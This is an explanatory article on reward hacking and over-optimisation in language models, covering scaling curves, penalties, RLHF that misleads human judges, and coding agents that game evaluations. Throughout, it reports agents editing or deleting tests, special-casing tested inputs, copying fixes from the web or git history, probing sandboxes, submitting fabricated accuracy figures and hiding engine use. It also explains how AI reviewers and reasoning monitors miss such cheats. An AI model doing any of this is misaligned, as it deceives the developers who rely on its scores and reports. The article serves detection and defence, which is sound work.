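Gao and colleagues studied how the true reward changes with d. Collecting enough human judgements to draw precise curves would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and used the 6-billion-parameter model's scores as the gold reward.

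The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy kept rising. These curves fitted the gain in gold reward over the starting policy:

- best-of-n sampling: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a describes the early gains, and b describes how strongly further optimisation reduces them.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2 in the best-of-n curve, and that the proxy rises by one point per unit of d.

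| d | Proxy gain | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |

The slope of the gold curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b) = 2.5. The gold gain there is a²/(4b) = 1.25, and it falls back to zero at d = a/b = 5. Between 2.5 and 5, the policy is over-optimised but still better than the initial policy. It meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking only when d exceeds 5.

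With best-of-n sampling, reaching d = 2.5 means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Reaching d = 5 would mean choosing from about 200 billion, which nobody would do. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. Its curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the gold gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope approaches infinity.

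Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so over-optimisation did less damage. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Of the only two policy sizes compared, the one with 6 billion parameters started higher and gained less than the one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

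Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold reward after its peak mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Random noise in the proxy would not produce this fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Then on average half of any gain in the proxy is real, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A gap between the two scores can therefore open early in a healthy run. The warning sign is that the gold reward has stopped rising while the proxy is still rising.

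### Later tests of the curves

The same shape appears in methods that skip the separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure and found that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

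In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the synthetic design with newer models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold reward, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy.

Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, KL). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the limit on the gain by only about 41%. In the experiments with the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to show which form is right. Those results rule out growth in proportion to M, which explained only 57.1%. With the larger proxies and noise-free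 labels, the square-root form predicted significantly better than log M.

The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with log M. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model. They have not tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

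Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings of texts that included summaries, translations and stories. They derived the forecast A√KL + B·KL for the early part of the curve. If d is the square root of KL, this is Ad + Bd², the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve. A measures how well the proxy lines up with human ratings. B measures how the benefit changes as selection concentrates on high-scoring items, and a negative B means that the gains are beginning to level off.

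Choi and colleagues estimated both numbers from 30% of the rated items and predicted the gain on the rest, with lower error than a forecast that used A alone. They tested this only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, slightly more than the divergence produced by moving from 50% to 70% long answers. In a small experiment that trained a policy, the gain was about half what the idealised calculation gives at the same KL. A developer can use the method to judge whether the first steps of training are likely to help, but not to find the peak.

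*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows in best-of-n sampling. It may rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If the conditions hold, a clear fall after a rise is a good reason to stop increasing n, but an early dip does not show that the proxy is useless.

On some tasks, training never improves performance on the real goal, so there is no peak at which to stop. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models small grid-based tasks with an observed reward and a hidden measure of what the designers wanted. In one task, the agent is meant to water tomatoes but can also earn observed reward by making them look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one without any training on the task. When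 the researchers trained smaller models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the observed reward rose while the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. Stopping early would only have returned the developer to the starting policy, because the models settled on a locally rewarding strategy before they found the intended one.

### Following both scores during a run

To find the peak in an actual training run, a developer can do the following:

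1. Before training, choose a gold measure and a fixed set of prompts. Keep both out of the policy's training and the reward model's.
2. Save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at regular intervals. Have each one answer the prompts, and record its proxy score, gold score and KL divergence.
3. Plot both scores against d. If the gold score levels off or falls while the proxy rises, pause the run.
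4. Read answers from before and after the gold score's peak to find out what changed.
5. Return to the best checkpoint, or repair the reward, and continue from there.
6. Test the chosen checkpoint on new prompts that played no part in choosing it.

The last step matters because the highest of 20 noisy scores is partly high by luck. Noise can also create false peaks. If the gold measure is a win rate from 500 comparisons, its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent win rates is about 3.2 points, so a drop from 60% to 57% could easily be chance. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint usually makes the comparison more precise.

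KL comparisons are safest between checkpoints from the same method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach a similar result, so a safe KL budget for one is a poor guide to a safe budget for the other. KL also counts changes unrelated to the reward, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter behaviour.

If the problem is that the policy now writes answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, the developer can collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run of length d into k such rounds adds b d ln k to the gold reward. With b = 0.5 and d = 2.7, four rounds would add about 1.9 to the earlier peak of 1.36. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.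 New rounds would not remove the loss from ordinary noise in the proxy.

### Penalties on distance

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model is a multiple of the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score at any given KL was the same with or without this penalty. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, so it worked like early stopping. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

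Laidlaw and colleagues argue for a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = Σ π(y)² / π₀(y) − 1.

A χ² penalty penalises a policy much more heavily than a KL penalty does for making very unlikely answers common. For example, one policy might go from giving long answers 50% of the time to 70%, while another goes from writing a piece of gibberish once in a million answers to once in a hundred. Both changes have a KL divergence of about 0.08, but χ² is 0.16 for the first and about 100 for the second.

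The chi-squared penalty also comes with a guarantee. If the proxy and the true reward have correlation r under the starting policy, and each gain is measured in standard deviations under that policy, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)].

Suppose r is 0.8 and the shift towards long answers raises the proxy by 0.4 standard deviations. The guaranteed true gain is then (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.4)/0.8, or 0.2 standard deviations. For the gibberish, the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy rises by more than 6 standard deviations. Developers rarely know r exactly, so they must estimate it with a gold measure.

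Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in several environments. In the chatbot experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. In the glucose experiment, the policy gave insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin.

| True reward | Chatbot | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16.37 | −2.28 | −72.6 |
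| Trained with no penalty | 9.16 | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | 16.81 | −1.33 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | 16.94 | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| KL penalty on situations and actions | – | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | – | −1.15 | −47.6 |

For the chatbot, the difference between the two penalties is small, at half the standard deviation of the KL result across five training runs (0.27). Both penalties did far better than none, but early stopping would too, so the results do not contradict those of Gao and colleagues. The table shows only the penalty strength that gave the best true reward for each method, and a developer would need a gold measure to choose it.

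The choice of what to penalize mattered more in the glucose experiment. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the starting policy in its actions, but the small changes add up and take patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the situations the policy reaches can catch this. Penalizing actions and penalizing situations are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ for agents that take many steps.

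### Ensembles and bounded rewards

Another option is to train several reward models and trust their scores less when they differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a way to estimate how uncertain the reward is. The developer can, for example, use the lowest score or subtract a penalty from the average based on how much the scores differ.

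Suppose four reward models score a piece of gibberish at 40, 3, −2 and 5, and a good answer at 6, 5, 7 and 6. The gibberish has the higher average (11.5 compared with 6), but the good answer has the higher minimum (5 compared with −2), so training on the minimum favours the good answer.

This works only when the models make different mistakes. If all four were trained on the same comparisons, they may all give longer answers higher scores, and their agreement would make those scores look trustworthy. In a 2023 study, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

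Developers can also limit the effect of extreme scores, for instance by passing each score through a sigmoid centred on the starting policy's typical score. In Zhang and colleagues' gibberish experiment, a sigmoid centred on 15 would change the average score of GPT-5's answers from 17.48 to 0.92 and that of the best nonsense from 43.78 to almost exactly 1. The nonsense would still lead by 0.08, but that may be too small to offset the KL penalty for writing it. Best-of-n sampling would make the same choice, because the sigmoid does not change the order of the scores.

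A cap doesn't help when a shortcut already earns the top score. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write programs, giving each program a reward of 1 if it passed two simple tests and 0 otherwise. Human approval of the programs rose by 14.3 percentage points, but their correctness barely changed.

### The gold measure is also a proxy

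All these checks depend on the gold measure, which in the synthetic experiments is just a larger or better-trained reward model. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) used one that agreed with human preferences in 75.2% of validation comparisons. No model could reach 100%, because human choices are themselves inconsistent, but some of the remaining disagreements could be systematic mistakes by the model. Laidlaw and colleagues found that their chatbot's "true" reward could itself be hacked with enough optimisation, so they did not train on it to set an upper limit.

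Even a carefully designed measure can give credit for the wrong reason. One of Çağatan and Zhao's tasks tests whether an agent avoids interfering with its own shutdown. A version of the language model Qwen3 got an excellent hidden score of 41.27, but its written reasoning showed that it had walked into the shutdown tile because it mistook the tile for an item to collect.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want. A gold curve can therefore keep rising after progress toward the intended goal has stopped. This is most likely when the gold measure has the same weakness as the reward, for example when both depend on quick human impressions.

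### When training misleads the human judges

Wen and colleagues tested this with people, using two models with 7 billion parameters each. A language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. A coding model wrote programs. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions per task.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. None of them knew which version of the model had produced an output. The correct answers came from people who had worked without a time limit, and a program counted as correct only if it passed a full set of tests.

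For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They trained the coding model on the two simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 31.3%, then 45.7% |
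| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0%, then 65.1% | 46.7%, then 70.2% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments. The last row covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a change in which questions the model could answer does not explain the increase. Nor were the judges spending less time, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs afterward.

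After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The coding model wrote harder-to-read programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed others. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models were correct more often and their wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests that the faulty reward was the cause.

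These results may not apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. The human data still suggest that a policy trained on a faulty reward can mislead careful judges, but they are weak evidence that standard training would produce such a policy.

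Other work does find that a model can win more approval while becoming less honest. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on a benchmark called Marketplace. More than 80% of the trained model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. All four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with technically true statements).

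One remedy is to judge an answer later, once its outcome can be considered. In *RLHS* (2025), a second model simulates what the user would do after reading an answer and how that would turn out, and the evaluator sees this simulation before judging the answer. In an online user study, the method helped people make decisions that served them better and left them more satisfied. However, an unrealistic simulation could add errors of its own.

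A developer who relies on human judges can also check them during training by including questions with known answers at each checkpoint and recording how often the judges accept the policy's wrong answers. Suppose half the policy's answers are correct at two checkpoints, and the judges accept 80% of the correct ones both times. If they accept 40% of the wrong answers at the first checkpoint and 65% at the second, overall approval rises from 60% to 72.5% even though the policy is no more accurate. The approval rate alone would look like progress, but the rise in accepted wrong answers would show that the judges had become easier to mislead.

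## Checking whether a coding agent solved the task or gamed the tests

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Developers usually score its work with automatic tests. The students who judged the programs in Wen and colleagues' study had little time and only the tests they wrote themselves. A developer checking a coding agent has more evidence, including a record of every command the agent ran.

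In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguished two ways an agent can cheat on an evaluation, and no single check catches both. In grader gaming, the agent exploits a gap in the scoring, for instance by writing a program that handles only the tested inputs. In solution contamination, the agent gets information that reveals the answer, as Claude Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp.

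| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run the finished work on hidden tests | Programs that fit only the visible tests | Copied fixes that really work, and shortcuts the hidden tests also allow |
| Compare the test files with saved copies | Deleted or rewritten tests | Tricks inside the solution |
| Read the transcript | Looked-up answers | Cheating with a plausible excuse |
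| Close the loophole and run the task again | How much of the score depended on it | Loopholes that are still open, and answers remembered from training |
| Set a version with no honest solution | Willingness to cheat when stuck | How often the agent cheats on ordinary tasks |

### Running the work on hidden tests

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems. The agents could see and edit the test script and most of the test cases. The researchers hid 30% of each problem's cases, up to ten, and ran the finished programs on them. A program that just stores the visible answers should fail the hidden cases.

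On the 145 problems with clear instructions, nine submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Human reviewers judged four of the nine to be honest attempts, each of which had failed only one hidden test. Three programs from Anthropic's Claude Code passed every test, including the hidden ones, using rules of thumb that do not solve the problem in general, because none of the test cases exposed the flaw. Other programs contained stored answers but failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who examined only passing programs would have missed them.

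In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), the visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features that the instructions already require to work together. For a database, a visible test might join two tables, while a hidden one joins them, groups the results and filters the groups. The 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000.

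Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. With Claude Code, the pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Large gaps were more common on large tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent's supposed compiler was 2,900 lines of code built around a table of memorised test inputs.

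Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. The memorising compiler is plainly a cheat, but an agent may produce the same gap by honestly trying and failing to make a database's features work together. Only someone who reads the code can tell the two apart. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports a similar problem from training experiments that compared exploitable tests with secure ones. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weaker tests had missed.

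Hidden tests can also be faulty. OpenAI has audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, for flawed tasks. A developer should first confirm that a known correct solution passes the tests, as Zhao and colleagues did for every task.

### Looking for changes to the test files

Comparing the test files with saved copies takes little effort, and for some models it catches most of the cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks from real software projects, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests.

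OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 also gamed tests without editing the test files. They wrote special cases for the tested inputs, kept hidden records so that the same input could produce different outputs, and redefined when two values count as equal. In one case, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, which let it pass two contradictory tests.

A solution can be correct even if the agent edited the test file. In six of the *EvilGenie* runs, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script, and its solution was correct every time. Gabor and colleagues think the model had probably learned to clean up test files it had written itself. The developer should restore the original tests and rerun them before scoring the work, and treat the edit as separate evidence about the agent's behaviour.

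### Reading the transcript for retrieved answers

An agent that copies the real fix will pass even well-designed tests without altering them. This is a serious weakness of benchmarks such as SWE-Bench Pro, which take their tasks from past changes to software projects. The agent receives the code as it was before the change, but the finished version may be on the public web or in the project's Git history, which records changes to the code.

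*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An AI auditor, which was not told which attempts had passed, read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-Bench Pro at its maximum effort setting. In 57% of the runs, the model found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the project's history. The model had retrieved the answer in 63% of the successful runs.

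NIST also uses AI reviewers. Each one sees the transcript, the score and the intended solution, then rates from 1 to 10 how confident it is that a particular kind of cheating took place. NIST averages several reviewers' ratings and reports cases with an average of at least 5. For the older models it tested, NIST estimated that successful cheating occurred in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and at least 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified.

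AI reviewers catch a larger share of cheats on small tasks than on large ones. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to find known cheats. The models caught 86–89% of them on short programming problems, but on larger software projects Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57–65%. Some of the missed cheats came with a plausible justification. In one task, an agent was supposed to stop a program from using outdated setting names, but a doctored test required the old names. The agent gave the old names priority, citing "backward compatibility", and the reviewer accepted this.

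People should therefore check a sample of transcripts, including some that the reviewer passed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) did this for automatic rules that searched agents' logs for cheating. Three of 50 flagged runs were false alarms, and none of 50 unflagged runs contained cheating. However, finding none in 50 is compatible with cheating in up to about 6% of unflagged runs. The rules flagged only 6.5% of all runs, so that many missed cases would nearly double the total.

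### A score of 80, an audit and a rerun

Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, and an audit finds that it looked up 30 of the 80 answers. The developer removes the answers, runs all 100 tasks again, and the agent solves 58. In the simplest case, the results break down like this:

| Outcome in the first run | Tasks | Solved in the first run | Solved in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without looking up the answer | 50 | 50 | 50 |
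| Solved by looking up the answer | 30 | 30 | 8 |
| Failed | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 58 |

The score of 80 is too high because it includes 22 tasks that the agent could solve only with the answer in reach. Excluding all 30 tasks where the agent looked up the answer lowers the score to 50, which is too low because the agent could have solved some of them without looking. The audit shows only how the agent solved those 30 tasks the first time, so it can't establish whether the agent could have solved them another way.

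Leaving out the 30 tasks the agent looked up does not help either, because the other 70 may be easier. The agent solved 50 of those 70, or 71%, but in this example it could solve only 27% of the 30 without looking them up.

The rerun's score of 58 is the best estimate of the agent's ability, but it isn't exact. With 100 tasks, the standard error is about 5 points. Real agents also vary between runs, so they may fail a task they solved before, or the reverse. Cutting off the web can make the score too low by removing documentation that a programmer would legitimately use, and the agent may remember some fixes from its training data, which makes the score too high. Several reruns would reduce the random error but not these biases.

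Cursor's figures follow the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in the open environment, but 63% of its successes used a retrieved answer. Removing those successes would leave a score of about 32%. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model scored 73.0%, which is 14 points below the original score and 41 points above the 32% estimate.

### Closing the loophole

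For its reruns, Cursor deleted each project's history before the agent started and restored it only for scoring. It also blocked network access, except to a list of sites that supply software packages. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, so the original score had made it look much better at programming than it was. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a percentage point.

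The same loophole can mislead developers during training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes a training run at the AI company Poolside in which the score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. The team became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks did not make the same jump, and they found that the agent had access to project history that should have been removed.

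Blocking one way to cheat may not be enough once a model has learned to look for others. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the usual links from each project to its later versions before training a coding agent. As training went on, the agent learned to reconnect the project to the code-hosting site GitHub or download the later version with general web tools. Agents in *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), another training project, also retrieved the original source code from GitHub.

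The Qwen team could not turn off the network because the agent needed it to install software and read documentation. They instead blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word for a download tool, and told the agent why. They then plotted the SWE-bench Verified score over training with and without this blocker. Without it, the agent increasingly used Git commands to retrieve the reference fix, so that curve reflects both programming skill and success at finding answers. After inspecting transcripts by hand, the team reported that the cheating had effectively stopped when the blocker was on. The curve with the blocker is therefore the better guide to progress, although a filter that looks for particular words could still miss a new way to retrieve the fix.

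Barriers to exploits can work without making honest work harder. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs, first in an ordinary environment and then in one with protected scoring files, stricter checks and less access to other files. The share of runs with an exploit fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

A sealed environment stops cheating from succeeding, but the agent may still try. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran eight models, plus Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline, three times on each of 20 tasks from three large software projects. Gui blocked the network, removed all later versions of the code, and made the files read-only, but nearly every model still searched for the answer.

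Gui ranked the attempts by how far they went beyond normal engineering:

- **Low severity:** looking for later versions in the project's history or on the web.
- **High severity:** searching Git's internal storage for deleted versions.
- **Critical severity:** searching the rest of the computer for newer source code or hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sandbox.

Viewing the full project history with a routine command did not count, and neither did remembering a fix from training. Some entries are still debatable. Gui listed searches of installed packages as critical, but acknowledged that they were probably ordinary engineering in one task that involved repairing a build system.

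That was the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour fell into any of Gui's categories. Gui concludes that earlier problems with Claude models have been resolved, but Cursor found that the same model retrieved answers in most of its successful runs. Gui also counted failed attempts to use the blocked network, so the block does not explain the difference. The two studies used different tools, prompts and tasks, and Jain notes that hacking attempts increased when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Little or no hacking in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that a model will not hack in another.

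### Setting a task with no honest solution

To build *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues had a language model alter the tests of existing coding tasks. In one version, it changed a single expected result, so a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions implied 2. In the other, it added a test that contradicted an existing one. For the larger tasks, the researchers discarded altered tests that the original solution still passed.

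The model was instructed to follow the written task description, leave the tests alone, and stop to report any test that was wrong, so the correct score was zero. On 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions with one changed result and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On short programming problems with one changed result, it passed only 2.9%.

These percentages do not show how often GPT-5 cheats in normal use, where an honest solution usually exists. They are more useful for comparing precautions:

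- Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and prevented edits, though not tricks inside the solution.
- Letting models submit repeatedly, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.
- Giving models a way to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

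### What written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes this reasoning openly describes the shortcut. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to train a model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that the program never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty file along with made-up accuracy figures. Its reasoning described this as prioritising a valid submission in the time available.

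Such a passage is good evidence of how the agent got its score. It is weaker evidence that the agent knew it was breaking a rule, since the agent described the shortcut as a practical decision. Innocent-looking reasoning is even weaker evidence that the agent took no shortcut, because many of the exploits in Thaman's study came with no explicit rationale. Penalising suspicious reasoning during training can also make a model's reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

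*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* offers a method called TRACE that does not depend on what the reasoning says. It assumes that taking a shortcut is easier than solving the problem, so a model that cheats will have its answer early. TRACE works as follows:

1. Cut the model's reasoning off at several points, such as after 20%, 40% and 60%.
2. Force the model to answer from each partial version, and record the average reward.
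3. Plot the reward against the share of the reasoning used, and calculate the area under the curve.
4. Compare that area with the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

For example, suppose a model that solves a problem honestly earns average rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 when it answers after each fifth of its reasoning, for an overall average of 0.38. A model that copies a hidden answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.94. The second model could have answered almost immediately, even though its explanation may be as long and convincing as the first model's.

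The researchers planted loopholes, such as a correct answer disguised as a problem number. They compared TRACE with a monitor, a language model that read the full reasoning, using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a detector catches most cheats and raises few false alarms. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with such hints, TRACE scored nearly 1.0 on mathematics and the monitor about 0.7. On programming problems, TRACE scored 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

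An early answer can also mean that the problem was easy, so a high TRACE score is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. The comparison with the earlier model assumes that the earlier model wasn't cheating. In one experiment, a small model stopped writing reasoning, so there was nothing for TRACE to cut short. The researchers tested TRACE on single answers, not on long agent runs with hundreds of commands. Using it also requires enough access to the model to interrupt its reasoning.

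### Do more capable models cheat more?

The studies give different answers:

| Study | What it measured | Result for more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Passing tests that contradict the instructions | Generally more cheating, but newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| Jain | Points lost when the answers were out of reach | Larger losses for newer Claude models, generally smaller ones for GPT models |
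| Zhao and colleagues | Gap between visible and hidden tests | Smaller gaps |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hacks flagged by an AI judge | No clear trend over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Impossible tests measure successful cheating, which takes skill, so they can miss weak models that try to cheat and fail. *SpecBench* has the opposite bias, because a weak model gets a larger gap when it honestly fails to combine features. A fixed set of problems also becomes easier as models improve. Gabor and colleagues point out that the decline they saw may only mean that hacking has moved to harder tasks.

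Exploit rates depend on training as well as capability. In Thaman's study, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 88.5% of tasks and o3 on 87.9%, but their exploit rates were 0% and 11.8%. Thaman also compared DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same pretrained model. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 exploited 0.6% of its tasks (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four types of task.

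This comparison fits the idea that reinforcement learning encourages hacking, but the two models' training also differed in other ways. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives more direct evidence by measuring models at successive stages of training. Reinforcement learning in an environment with a loophole raised one model's hacking rate on a different programming benchmark from 3% to 17% (Qwen3-8B).

A more capable model can find more exploits, but its training affects whether it uses them. In EleutherAI's experiments, a Qwen 3 model and a GPT-OSS model were trained on examples of hacks, and each found about 35% of new exploits when the prompt told it to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

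### Why cheating concentrates on hard tasks

Thaman made harder versions of the same tasks, with more data and tighter limits, but left the available exploits unchanged. None of the 13 models cheated less on the harder versions. The cheating rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for R1-Zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had not cheated on the standard tasks, reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Taken alone, those two increases could be due to chance, but the pattern across all the models is unlikely to be.

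The likely reason is that solving the task honestly took more steps on hard tasks, while the shortcut took no more than before. A typical honest solution needed 12 tool calls on a standard task and 23 on a hard one. In one log-analysis task, the honest method took about eight calls, while o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two.

Training can strengthen this preference. If a model never solves a difficult task honestly, only attempts that cheat earn a reward, so reinforcement learning makes cheating more likely. Gui suggests that models picked up the habit of searching for answers from training environments that leaked them. The Qwen team saw this kind of habit develop during training, but Gui's study did not examine how the models it tested had learned it.

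Gui's results also suggest that difficulty matters, but less firmly. The two tasks on which no model searched for an answer were correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file type to a list. But Gui measured difficulty by how much a model's reward varied between attempts, which is also low for tasks that the model always fails. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports the same tendency from experience. Models oversold or left out work mostly on large tasks and on those that a program cannot easily check.

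Cheating seems to depend on how much easier the shortcut is than the honest solution. This would explain why models in *ImpossibleBench* cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, which seems to contradict the earlier findings. Those tasks had no honest solution at any difficulty, so making them harder only made it harder to understand the code well enough to cheat. A developer should therefore test an agent on tasks as hard as its real work, since a clean result on easier ones may not carry over.

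### When the instruction was unclear

People can agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it cheated. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which a model had to beat a strong chess program. According to the prompt, the test measured "your ability to play chess" and only a win would score. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used Stockfish, a chess engine on the same computer, in all 20 games. It won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned Stockfish in its final answers.

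Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. Astra read the file, did not use the engine in any of five games, and lost them all. A result from only five games is compatible with a true rate of engine use as high as 45%, but that is still far below 20 out of 20. In another version, Hoang changed "your ability" to "your own reasoning", and Astra used the engine in one game out of ten.

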